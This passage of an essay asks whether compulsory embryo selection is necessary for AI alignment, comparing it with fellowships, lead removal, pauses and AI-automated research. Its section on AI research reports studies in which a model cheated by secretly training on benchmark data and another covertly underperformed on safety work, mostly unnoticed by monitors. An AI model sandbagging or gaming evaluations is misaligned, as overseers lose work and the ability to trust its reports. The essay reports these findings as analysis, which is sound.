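The cost of training is a more useful guide to the cost of adding someone to the field than donations per person. Donations in 2025 came to about $515,000 for each of the 1,100 people in the field, but this figure is a poor guide because the money also buys computing power and many of those people work for companies or governments.

Ryan Kidd of MATS puts the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800 and says that 80 per cent of those who took part before 2025 now work on AI safety. Many would have done so anyway. MATS (2026) received about 2,200 applications for roughly 120 places in summer 2026, so it could choose already strong candidates. In its survey of former fellows, 32 said the programme had improved their research or technical skills, 30 said it had strengthened their CVs and 24 said it had given them professional connections. A better CV helps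 one applicant beat another but does not necessarily give the field an extra researcher. The survey also probably overstates the programme's benefits, because successful alumni are more likely to answer.

If half of the fellows who stay in the field would have entered it without MATS, a hundred extra fellows would add 40 researchers, at about $102,000 each. For its ten-week autumn programme, MATS (2026) advertised a stipend of $5,000 a month and $8,000 a month for computing. MATS's *Summer 2026* offers some fellows a further 6 to 12 months. If every fellow stayed for an extra year at those monthly rates, the cost would rise to about $490,000 per additional researcher.

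For embryo selection, suppose that:

- IVF and testing cost $20,000 per child;
- selection adds 5 IQ points;
- alignment research requires an IQ above 145;
- one person in 1,000 above that level takes it up.

The last assumption is generous. Even if all 600 technical researchers have IQs above 145, they make up only about one in 18,000 people with IQs that high. Under these assumptions, selection would produce one extra person with an IQ above 145 for every 400 children, at a cost of $8 million, and one extra researcher for every 400,000 children.

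Strong enhancement would do much better. Suppose it costs $1 billion to develop over ten years and raises the average IQ of 100,000 children to 150. With the same medical costs, it would add about 63 researchers.

| | Fellowship | Embryo selection | Strong enhancement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per additional researcher | $100,000 to $490,000 | $8 billion | $48 million |
| Years before the researcher starts | About 1 | About 20 | About 30 |
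| Chance that AGI has not arrived by then, at a hazard of 5% a year | 95% | 36% | 21% |

These figures count the whole cost of enhancement as spending on AI safety, although parents might want it for other reasons and enhanced people would do other valuable work. They also depend heavily on how many of those people choose to work on alignment. If one in ten did so instead of one in 1,000, strong enhancement would cost about $480,000 per researcher, roughly the same as the longer fellowship. The delay would remain, but so would the main argument for strong enhancement, which is that its researchers might be better than anyone a fellowship could recruit.

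### How many very able people already exist

A normal distribution gives a rough idea of how many people recruiters could approach. The table below also supposes, unrealistically, that every one of the roughly 130 million children born in the world each year gained five IQ points:

| IQ above | Standard deviations above average | People alive now | Extra people born each year through selection | Years of births needed to match the people alive now |
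|---|---|---|---|---|
| 145 | 3 | 11 million | 320,000 | 33 |
| 160 | 4 | 250,000 | 12,000 | 21 |
| 175 | 5 | 2,300 | 160 | 14 |
| 190 | 6 | 8 | 0.8 | 10 |

Even a selection programme covering every birth on Earth would take 33 years to add as many people with IQs above 145 as there are today, and the last of them would need another 20 years to grow up. If one couple in fifty used selection, the same increase would take more than 1,600 years. Selection adds proportionately more people at the highest IQs, but recruitment still has a large initial advantage. If recruiters persuaded one in 1,000 of the people now above 145 to work on alignment, the field would have about 11,000 technical researchers, eighteen times as many as in 2025.

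However, recruiters can't find people more able than anyone alive today. The same distribution predicts 0.01 people with an IQ above 205, so there is probably nobody at that level. Fellowships therefore can't recruit the people Yudkowsky and Soares hope for, who would be a step or two beyond Einstein and von Neumann.

The numbers in the table are much less precise than they look. Test makers choose the scoring scale so that results follow a normal distribution, and they check it on samples of a few thousand people. A sample that size can't show how many people score above 175, because it would probably contain none. The calculation also assumes that the whole world has the same average and spread as the groups used to calibrate the tests, and the 8 billion people it counts include infants and retirees.

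IQ is also an imperfect measure of the ability that matters here. IQ tests consist of short questions with known answers, while an alignment researcher may spend years working out which question to ask. If the correlation between IQ and talent for this research were 0.5, people six standard deviations above average in IQ would, on average, be only three above average in that talent. The best alignment researcher alive would then probably not be among the eight people at the top of the table.

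Enhancement has this problem too. Adding 50 IQ points, or 3.3 standard deviations, would raise research talent by about 1.7 standard deviations if the genes for IQ and research talent overlapped to the same extent. Recruiters can judge adults by what they have already discovered instead of by IQ, whereas parents choosing an embryo have only a genetic score that predicts a test result.

### Research done by AI

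Governments could also use AI to increase the amount of research without recruiting more people. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI able to solve alignment would already be dangerous, but less capable systems might still do part of the research.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this on ten faults that benchmarks can measure, including deception, inventing facts and agreeing with whatever the user believes. For each fault, five copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then trained a small open model with that method for about half an hour, checked the score and tried again. For every fault, the highest-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark that the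 copies had never seen. Chen and colleagues then tried a leading method for each fault on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size, and the improvements held.

They compared the AI's methods with ideas from 28 people who had worked in AI safety for two and a half years on average. Each person had up to eight hours to devise a method, and together they covered seven of the ten faults. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Each copy of the AI cost about $4 an hour, so running five copies for that long would have cost about $130 in computing, excluding the training of the small models. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid, a human researcher would cost $1,200 for eight hours, or about $300,000 for a year. Giving the AI a human idea to start from did not improve its results.

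Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was not quite fair. The people could not revise their ideas after seeing the results, while the AI's winning method was the best of about 150 attempts, so it probably benefited from luck. Monitors caught the AI cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs, for example by secretly training on benchmark data, and they may have missed other cases.

The biggest limitation is that each fault already had a benchmark, so the AI could find out within an hour whether an idea had worked. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a system much more capable than its makers will remain safe. On problems like that, a researcher has to judge an idea before anyone can measure its results, and AI models seem to be poor at this.

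In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better, using 92 pairs that experts had judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for a human. Random guessing would reach 60 per cent about one time in thirty, so this result could partly be luck. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November, two scored close to chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

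*IdeaTaste* (2026) found a similar weakness more generally when it compared more than 90,000 AI-written research proposals in four fields with papers that human researchers published in 2026. The models were fairly good at finding topics that people went on to study but much worse at proposing concrete ways to study them. When experts rated both without knowing which were AI-written, the AI proposals fell furthest behind the human papers on chance of success.

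A model may also do safety research badly on purpose. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10 per cent of the graded items in coding tasks presented as safety research, and about 16 per cent in matching tasks presented as work on making AI more capable. The model did not say that it was doing less, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the underperformance.

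The underperformance was associated with ethical doubts about the work. Some of the tasks were questionable, such as teaching models to evade monitoring, and an open refusal might have been the right response to them. But a laboratory that relied on this model would lose more than a third of the work without knowing it. An earlier OpenAI model had shown almost no such gap. More capable AI systems that do research may therefore need more supervision from people, who are already the scarcest part of the field.

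Some of the people MATS interviewed expect the same. They said experienced engineers benefit more from AI tools because they notice when the AI has written bad code, while beginners often accept it. Organisations expect that within two to five years they will need fewer junior people to run experiments and more people with good judgement. Fellowships add researchers at low cost, but that may soon matter less because AI could do much of what a new fellow now does.

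### Enhancing adults

Senior researchers are scarce, and a drug or brain implant that made the existing ones more capable could help long before any selected embryo grew into an adult. It would also be easier to justify than embryo selection, since adults could decide for themselves whether to accept the risk.

Benson-Tilsen agrees that enhancing adults would be better if it worked. He says he would probably give up most of his current work to join an adult enhancement project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Without one, he doubts adult methods would arrive any sooner, because nobody knows how to make a healthy adult much more intelligent.

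Geneticists can learn which variants go with higher intelligence by studying people who already exist, but someone testing a brain implant has to operate on a volunteer and perhaps wait a year for a single result. Animal tests can show whether the procedure is safe, but not whether it would make a person better at philosophy or mathematics. The adult brain is also hard to change because it has lost much of a child's flexibility, and the skull and blood-brain barrier make it difficult to deliver drugs or cells. Even after a successful procedure, the volunteer might need years to learn new ways of thinking.

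He also expects brain implants and cell transplants to attract less commercial support than reproductive methods because their market is much smaller. Many parents would pay for a healthier child, and the same laboratories could later select for intelligence. According to Manifund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to give only $2 million to $4 million for human self-enhancement and empowerment in its 2026 funding round.

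These are good reasons to expect slow progress, though Benson-Tilsen admits he could easily be wrong. They are weaker reasons for a compulsory policy. If an adult method took eight three-year rounds of experiments, it would be ready in 24 years. On his timetable, the first strongly enhanced children would start work in 25 to 30 years. The adult method would be at least as fast and much less restrictive. To show that it could not replace reproductive enhancement, he has to rely on his other claim, that strong reprogenetics would probably work and adult methods might never work.

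That claim seems right at present. But so little money has gone into adult methods that a government could hardly tell a court it had seriously tried them.

### Removing lead

Lead damages children's brains, and governments can reduce exposure by enforcing bans on leaded paint and similar products. A commenter on *New cause area* recommended this approach, referring to the charity Lead Exposure Elimination Project, and put the cost at less than $1 per IQ point but gave no source. By comparison, embryo selection that costs $20,000 and adds five IQ points costs $4,000 per point.

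Benson-Tilsen's objection that the world needs more exceptionally able people doesn't rule out lead removal, because a small IQ gain across a large population also increases the number of people with very high IQs. Suppose a programme spends $20 million to raise the IQs of ten million children by two points each. If their IQs follow the usual distribution, about 7,200 more of them will score above 145, at roughly $2,800 per additional person. Embryo selection costs $8 million per additional person. Even if the commenter's cost estimate for lead removal is a hundred times too low, lead removal costs less than $300,000 per additional person.

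The advantage shrinks if other hardships also hold the children back. If their average score were 85, only about 235 more children would score above 145, at a cost of $85,000 each, and many might never get the education they needed to become researchers. Lead removal would still be much cheaper than embryo selection, take no longer to produce adult researchers, and restrict little except the sale of poisonous products. This makes it a strong alternative to the kind of selection parents can buy now.

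Removing lead from children's environments is not an alternative to strong enhancement. As Benson-Tilsen points out, the same lead can be removed only once. After children stop being poisoned, removal brings no further gains, and it never raises anyone's ability above what it would have been in a clean environment.

### Whether alignment needs a rare insight

Benson-Tilsen argues that alignment research is short of deep ideas rather than money, and compares solving alignment within 15 years to asking the ancient Greeks to reach the Moon in that time. If the comparison holds, hiring more researchers would not help much.

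We can also state this objection using the formula for choosing among embryos. If only the best researcher matters, the field's chances depend on E(n), the expected highest value among n random people. The best of 600 would be about 3.1 standard deviations above the average of their population, the best of 6,000 about 3.7 and the best of 60,000 about 4.3. So making the field ten times larger raises the expected ability of its best member by only about 0.6 standard deviations, or 9 points on an IQ scale. Adding 30 points to everyone would help as much as making the field about 5,000 times larger.

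Recruiters can approach someone who has already solved a famous problem, which is a much better way to find exceptional talent than hiring thousands of people at random.

Few people who score five standard deviations above average have tried to solve alignment. About one in 18,000 people who score above three standard deviations work on it. If the rate were the same for the 2,300 people above five, the expected number in the field would be 0.13. The true number may be higher, because the problem attracts people who enjoy hard puzzles. But the organisations counted in 2025 employed only about a dozen people who worked mainly on the theory of alignment or of intelligent agents. Most other technical researchers studied existing AI systems. So the fact that today's researchers have not found the necessary ideas is weak evidence that nobody alive could find them.

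Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, is beginning to test this. He was already moving from number theory to AI when he won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in July 2026, according to the Harvard Society of Fellows' *Former Junior Fellow Jacob Tsimerman Awarded Fields Medal* (2026). Hemmadi (2026) reports that he took leave to work on AI safety at OpenAI, and in September he announced the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which he co-founded to bring other mathematicians into the field. Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million for the institute twelve days after their first conversation.

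Tsimerman agrees with part of Benson-Tilsen's diagnosis. "We don't have the right ideas yet to make a safe superintelligence," he says in Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*. He thinks mathematicians are used to working on problems before they have the right ideas. The institute's first full research semester starts in January 2027, so it has no results to judge yet. If several dozen people of his ability worked on the problem for ten years and made no progress, the case for needing more capable people would be much stronger.

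The experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that some alignment problems don't need rare insight. On faults with a good benchmark, an AI made steady progress by trying many methods, even though the ideas it explored didn't become more varied. But Benson-Tilsen could accept this and reply that the problems without a benchmark are the ones that could kill everyone.

To match enhancement in Benson-Tilsen's example, recruitment would have to save the same ten years. Ordinary researchers would have to work 25 per cent faster from now on, finishing fifty years of work in forty. If a field ten times larger made progress only 25 per cent faster, recruitment would match enhancement in this example, and premise 3 would be true.

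If alignment is like most sciences, in which more people usually make at least some difference, recruiting more researchers would probably bring a solution sooner. But if nobody alive could have the necessary ideas, no number of recruits would change the date.

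## Whether the alternatives replace enhancement or add to it

A supporter of enhancement could agree that pauses, research grants and recruitment lower the risk from AI, but still deny that they make enhancement unnecessary. A building with smoke alarms still needs fire escapes, because alarms wake people up and fire escapes get them out. If a pause and enhancement also do different jobs, a government might need both, and having one would be no reason to reject the other.

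### Goals and subgoals

The best defence of this reply comes from public health ethics. Allen and Selgelid (2017), in *Necessity and least infringement conditions in public health ethics*, point out that two measures can share an overall goal but have different subgoals. During an epidemic, quarantine and a larger supply of medication both protect the public, but quarantine stops the disease from spreading, while medication reduces the harm to people who have caught it.

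Suppose that quarantine or medication alone would save 100 lives and that both together would save 180. Medication works as well as quarantine and restricts people less, so quarantine seems to fail the necessity test. But if officials therefore gave up quarantine, 80 more people would die. Allen and Selgelid conclude that officials should use the test only to choose among measures with the same subgoal. Officials would then compare quarantine with other ways of slowing the spread, such as masks, but not with medication.

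Trade law contains a similar idea. Brazil banned imports of retreaded tyres (old tyres with a new tread) because they wear out sooner than new ones, and piles of discarded tyres catch fire and breed mosquitoes that carry dengue. The European Communities replied that Brazil could retread more of its own tyres and collect its waste tyres more effectively. In 2007 the WTO Appellate Body, which decided appeals in disputes between members of the World Trade Organization, held that these were not real alternatives. Brazil was already doing both, and replacing one part of a comprehensive policy with another would weaken the whole. (Brazil lost the case anyway, because it exempted neighbouring countries from the ban for reasons that had nothing to do with health.)

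A government defending compulsory embryo selection would probably cite this ruling, but could rely on it only if the government had already adopted the other measures. A state with no pause and a small research budget can't object that a pause and a larger budget are already part of its policy. The WTO Appellate Body also required the ban to make a material rather than marginal contribution to Brazil's aim. Brazil was restricting trade in tyres, which needs much less justification than requiring women to undergo egg retrieval.

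Allen and Selgelid's rule seems right for quarantine, but they do not explain how finely to divide subgoals. Officials could describe quarantine as a way to stop infection by people who ignore advice about masks, and masks would then no longer count as an alternative. Courts face the same difficulty when a government describes its aim so narrowly that only the measure it chose can achieve it.

### Which measures do the same job

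The number of rivals that enhancement has depends on how broadly the government describes the job:

| Measure | Lowers AI risk | Gains time | Adds problem-solving capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause or compute limits | Yes, while they hold | Yes | No |
| Research funding and recruitment | Probably | No | Yes, within about 1 to 10 years |
| AI that does alignment research | Yes, if people can trust it | No | Yes, so far mainly on measurable faults |
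| Enhancing adults | Perhaps | No | Perhaps, if anyone finds a method |
| Reproductive enhancement | Perhaps | Not while the children are growing up | Yes, after 20 to 30 years |

If the aim is to lower AI risk, all the measures in the table are alternatives to one another, and premise 3 needs no change. If the aim is to gain time, pauses and compute limits are alternatives only to each other, because the birth of a child does not slow AI development. If the aim is to add problem-solving capacity, a pause is not an alternative to enhancement, but grants, recruitment, AI researchers and methods for adults are.

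In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) separates the same jobs by imagining explorers in a dark cave whose walls are covered in toxic slime. They need a heat lamp to melt the slime (progress in making AI safe), a torch to see it (the ability to measure the danger), and the patience to wait until the way is clear (restraint in building more capable systems). Patient explorers are still stuck without the lamp, which only helps if they wait for it to work.

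In this analogy, a pause supplies patience, while recruits and enhanced people both work on the lamp. The distinction between subgoals therefore helps supporters of enhancement less than they might hope. It removes the pause, which restricts more people than any other alternative, but leaves grants and job offers, which restrict almost nobody, in the comparison.

Supporters could describe the job still more narrowly, as finding insights that nobody alive could have. Recruitment can't do that by definition, so only strong enhancement of children or adults, and perhaps AI, would be left. But supporters would then have to show that making AI safe requires such insights. It is an open question whether alignment is too hard for everyone now living, whereas nobody doubts that sick people benefit from medicine.

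### What a pause is for

Benson-Tilsen is right to ask "what is a pause for?" He compares a pause to bailing out a leaking boat, which keeps the crew afloat but does not mend the hull. New leaks will appear, so someone has to use the time to make repairs.

As Carlsmith understands their strategy, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want a global pause first, and then enhanced human labour to solve the problem. He uses "enhanced labour" to mean human work of much higher quality than anyone can do now. It could come from genetics, brain implants or whole brain emulation, which would copy a person's brain into a computer.

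But other kinds of research could accomplish the second step. Ordinary researchers could use a long pause to find a lasting solution. They would work more slowly than enhanced researchers, but they could start without waiting for a generation to grow up. AI might also do most of the research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith considers systems that do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. If people could build such systems safely, the systems could achieve everything human researchers would have, and much sooner.

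Carlsmith writes in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that it still matters how long researchers have at each stage of development, even if most of them are machines. He also disagrees with campaigners who would nearly abandon technical work to concentrate on slowing AI down. A pause combined with ordinary and automated research is therefore a complete plan that includes no enhancement.

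Enhanced people would have two advantages over AI systems that do research. They would inherit human motives by default, though Millidge doubts that this is enough to make them good. Enhancement could also continue during a very strict pause on AI development. Carlsmith notes that a pause has to leave room for the alignment research it is meant to allow time for. This is hard if the research involves training capable models. A halt to AI development would not stop anyone from studying genetics or raising children, so enhancement might become more useful as the pause gets stricter.

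On the other hand, developers can copy an AI researcher thousands of times and run the copies quickly, which nobody can do with a person. If AI systems as able as the best living experts had worked on alignment for years and failed, supporters of enhancement would need some reason to think that enhanced people would succeed.

A pause could also be permanent, with no second step. Carlsmith uses the term "costly non-failure" for outcomes in which humanity avoids losing control of AI but gives up some of the main benefits of superintelligence. A permanent ban would fit this description and would be a lasting solution. But it would have to hold for ever, even as better methods made dangerous systems cheaper to train, so Benson-Tilsen has good reason not to rely on it.

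### The value of doing both

The simple hazard model shows how a pause and enhancement would work together. Suppose the hazard is 5 per cent a year and ordinary researchers would find a lasting solution in year 50. A perfect ten-year pause removes the danger while research continues. Enhancement brings the solution forward by ten years.

| Policy | Years exposed to the hazard | Chance of reaching the solution safely |
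|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 | 7.7% |
| Ten-year pause | 40 | 12.9% |
| Enhancement | 40 | 12.9% |
| Both | 30 | 21.5% |

A ten-year pause and enhancement each add 5.2 percentage points to the chance of survival when done alone. Doing both adds 13.8 points, more than the sum of the separate gains (10.3 before rounding), because each removes ten years of exposure and so multiplies the chance of survival by about 1.67. After a pause, enhancement multiplies a higher starting chance, so it adds 8.6 points instead of 5.2.

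An imperfect slowdown can have a similar effect. In Benson-Tilsen's more detailed 2022 model, having the method ready in ten years instead of fifteen reduces the risk by 1.8 percentage points if the hazard is 5 per cent a year, and by 3.1 points if it is 3 per cent. Compute limits that made AI catastrophe less likely each year but did not prevent it could therefore make enhancement more valuable. The supporters' reply is correct insofar as a pause does not automatically make enhancement pointless.

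A long enough pause would, though:

| Length of the pause | Survival without enhancement | Survival with enhancement | Added by enhancement, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 12.9% | 5.2 |
| 10 years | 12.9% | 21.5% | 8.6 |
| 20 years | 21.5% | 35.8% | 14.4 |
| 30 years | 35.8% | 59.9% | 24.0 |
| 40 years | 59.9% | 100% | 40.1 |
| 50 years | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The figures of 100 per cent follow from assuming a perfect pause and a solution that is certain to arrive on time. Enhancement becomes more valuable as the pause gets longer, until it is almost long enough for ordinary researchers to finish. After that, the value of enhancement falls quickly to nothing. A pause can therefore complement enhancement or replace it, depending on how long the pause lasts.

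A 20-year pause without enhancement also gives the same 21.5 per cent chance of survival as a ten-year pause with it. So even a government that already had a ten-year pause would have to ask whether it could extend the pause instead of compelling parents to use embryo selection. Supporters can reply that the second ten years would be harder to enforce than the first, and they may well be right, but the necessity test is meant to examine that claim because it concerns which measure works better.

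This suggests a better way to apply the test to measures that work together. A court should start with the best package of milder measures, ask how much the disputed measure would add, and then ask whether a milder addition would achieve as much. In the epidemic, quarantine would pass the test if nothing milder could save the other 80 people, even if medication alone worked as well as quarantine alone.

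Other research also reduces what enhancement can add. Suppose automated alignment research has an independent 50 per cent chance of producing a lasting solution before year 40, provided that no catastrophe happens first. Enhanced people would then arrive too late to make a difference in half of all futures, so the value of enhancement falls from 5.2 points to 2.6, or from 8.6 to 4.3 with a ten-year pause.

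The assumption of independence favors enhancement. If AI researchers failed, it would likely be because alignment is extremely hard, which would also make enhanced people less likely to solve it. If enhanced people succeeded in only half of the futures where AI had failed, the 2.6 points would shrink to 1.3. The figure would not shrink if AI researchers failed for a reason that did not affect people, such as nobody trusting the systems enough to use their results.

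Benson-Tilsen also argues for adding enhancement to the existing effort by asking whether someone would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety, the 300th working on AI regulation or the third trying to speed up human intelligence amplification. The numbers are rhetorical, but the reasoning is sound. Very few people work on enhancement, so an extra researcher or million dollars might achieve more there than in a crowded field, even if enhancement as a whole matters less. This could persuade a donor to fund genetics research, which restricts nobody, but it gives a government no reason to compel parents.

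### What compulsion adds to voluntary enhancement

A government may want both enhancement and a pause without needing to force anyone to use enhancement. Voluntary and compulsory enhancement have the same subgoal, however the government describes it, because both produce more people with high ability. Under Allen and Selgelid's rule, they therefore count as competing alternatives. The relevant gain from a mandate is what it adds to permission, research and subsidies, not the whole value of enhancement.

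HIV screening is a useful precedent. Childress and colleagues, in *Public Health Ethics* (2002), recall early proposals to require HIV tests for pregnant women in America. There was no effective treatment at first, and they think those proposals failed all the conditions they set out. The case for screening became much stronger when researchers found that the drug zidovudine could prevent a mother from passing the virus to her child. But people still debated whether to require tests in high-risk communities or offer them to every pregnant woman. Childress and colleagues give priority to voluntary programmes wherever these will achieve the goal.

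Better evidence that enhancement works would similarly strengthen the case for having a programme, but it wouldn't settle whether the programme should be mandatory. A weak method, such as today's embryo selection, would have little effect without almost universal use, which a voluntary programme can't achieve. But removing lead and recruiting adults would add very able people much more cheaply, so compulsion would fail the comparison with those measures rather than with a voluntary programme.

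A strong method would need far fewer participants. If it raised children's average IQ to 150 and one American couple in fifty volunteered, about 72,000 children would be born this way each year. If one in 1,000 of those with IQs above 145 later chose alignment research, ten years of births would produce about 450 researchers. The field had about 600 technical researchers in 2025. The new researchers would be much more able on average than most people recruiters could find.

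Compulsory selection therefore looks hardest to defend when the method is either weak, because other measures do more, or strong, because volunteers may be enough. There might be a middle range where neither reason applies, but a government would have to show that the available technology fell within it.

A mandate would produce fifty times as many enhanced researchers as volunteering would, if both groups chose careers at the same rate, and the extra researchers would surely help somewhat. Suppose volunteers alone would bring the lasting solution forward to year 41, and compulsion would bring it forward to year 40. At an annual hazard of 5 per cent, the extra year adds about 0.6 percentage points to the chance of reaching the solution, while the volunteers account for the other 4.5 points of the gain.

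Even 0.6 points corresponds to about 50 million expected deaths, but a small rise in the annual hazard would cancel the gain. If the additional enhanced people helped AI companies as well as alignment research, and this raised the hazard from 5 to about 5.25 per cent from year 20 onwards, humanity would be slightly safer with volunteers alone. Nobody can predict how a generation will affect AI development precisely enough to rule out a quarter-point rise.

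A government also has several options between leaving parents alone and compelling them. To attract more volunteers, it could pay for IVF, make the procedure less unpleasant or publish honest figures on what it achieves. But Allen and Selgelid point out that a tax of a million per cent on sugary drinks would effectively be a ban. Similarly, a "voluntary" programme that cost refusing parents most of their income would be a mandate for nearly everyone, and a government shouldn't be able to avoid the test by calling it an incentive.

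The reply that the measures serve different purposes is therefore a good argument for allowing enhancement, and perhaps for funding it. Benson-Tilsen asks for little more than that. Someone who wants to make enhancement compulsory would have to argue separately that too few people would volunteer.

### Who has to prove that the alternatives work

Much of this depends on facts nobody knows, such as whether recruits could solve alignment and how many parents would volunteer. It therefore matters which side has the burden of proof.

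Childress and colleagues place "the burden of moral proof" on those who want to use coercion, who must believe in good faith that it is necessary and be able to support that belief with reasons. In many situations, they don't have to try milder measures first and show that these failed.

Allen and Selgelid object to this rule by citing a dispute about trans fats, which several American jurisdictions have banned from food. David Resnik argued that education and labelling might work as well as a ban. James Wilson and Angus Dawson replied that many people would very probably die while governments waited to find out. Allen and Selgelid reason that if supporters of a ban have to justify the lost freedom, people who want to delay it should arguably have to justify the lost benefits. They add that someone who calls a milder measure equally effective is making a factual claim and should offer evidence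 for it, not just say that the measure might work.

In *Burden of proof in bioethics*, Koplin and Selgelid (2015) criticise the same tactic in debates about organ sales and human enhancement. One side presents a plausible case, says its opponents must disprove it, and claims to have won the argument when they can't. Koplin and Selgelid conclude that the burden falls on policymakers, who must choose the policy with the best reasons behind it.

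This is fair criticism of some arguments against enhancement. Premise 3 is that at least one alternative would work as well, and an opponent can't show this just by listing alternatives. But "choose the policy with the best reasons" offers little guidance when the evidence for every policy is poor. Alexy's rule, which requires more certain evidence for more serious interference with a right, is more helpful.

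The rule explains why the trans fat example seems so persuasive. Banning one ingredient is a small loss to people who eat biscuits, and they could die if the ban is delayed, so weak evidence may be enough to justify it. Compulsory IVF seriously interferes with a woman's body and family life. The benefits lost by not requiring it could also be enormous, but that doesn't make them more likely.

Allen and Selgelid prefer a scale to pass-or-fail conditions. A policy would be more acceptable the more effective, proportionate and unrestrictive it was. The judgement could also reflect confidence in each estimate, so it would handle uncertainty better. However, they would let a very good result on one condition make up for a poor one on another, which is risky when the possible benefit is the survival of humanity. A one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing extinction equals eight million lives saved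 in expectation, and a determined official could use that figure to justify almost any violation of rights.

Courts have also divided the burden in different ways. Some Israeli judges presume that a law is constitutional and expect the challenger to identify a specific, clear alternative that would achieve the law's purpose while restricting the right significantly less. Bilchitz thinks this protects rights too weakly, because judges could avoid examining the government's reasons. He would presume against any limit on a right until the government justified it.

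Trade law has a practical compromise. The WTO Appellate Body requires the defending government to show that its measure is necessary, but not to begin by ruling out every conceivable alternative. The complaining government names the alternatives, and the defending government may then try to show that they would not provide the protection it wants or are not reasonably available, for example because their cost is prohibitive.

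If a human rights court did the same, parents who objected to compulsory selection would have to name pauses, research funding, recruitment and voluntary enhancement as alternatives, and give some evidence that these could work. The government would then have to explain why they would not be enough, alone or combined. Alexy's rule would determine how convincing that explanation had to be. This seems fair to both sides, since the parents know which policies they would prefer and the government has the staff and money to study them.

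### Trying milder measures first

A government can often try a mild measure and move to a stronger one if it fails. If labels do not reduce how much trans fat people eat, officials can ban trans fat a few years later. But enhancement takes so long that waiting could remove most of its value. Suppose that a programme started now would bring a lasting solution in year 40 instead of year 50. If the government first spent five years on other measures, the solution would arrive in year 45, and the gain at a hazard of 5 per cent would fall from 5.2 points to about 2.2. If it waited ten years, there would be no gain, because ordinary researchers would finish just as soon.

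Ten years without a catastrophe also would not prove that the other measures had worked. Supporters therefore have some grounds to argue that "try everything else first" amounts to rejecting enhancement.

But the delay is a reason to start research on the method early, not to compel parents early. Scientists can study how to make eggs from other cells while diplomats negotiate a pause and universities train alignment researchers. None of this limits a reproductive right. If a strong method takes five to ten years to develop, a government couldn't require parents to use it before then, so it would lose nothing by trying the milder measures in the meantime.

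By the time the method was ready, the government could see whether China and the United States had agreed to a pause and whether inspectors could enforce it. It could also see what mathematicians such as Tsimerman had achieved, and whether AI had begun to solve alignment problems that have no benchmark.

Voluntary enhancement would be even quicker to test. The immediate question would be how many parents wanted to take part, and clinics could count them within a year or two, so the government wouldn't need to wait twenty years for the children to grow up. If too few parents volunteered, officials could find out whether the reason was cost, fear of the procedure or dislike of the idea, and they could address the first two without forcing anyone.
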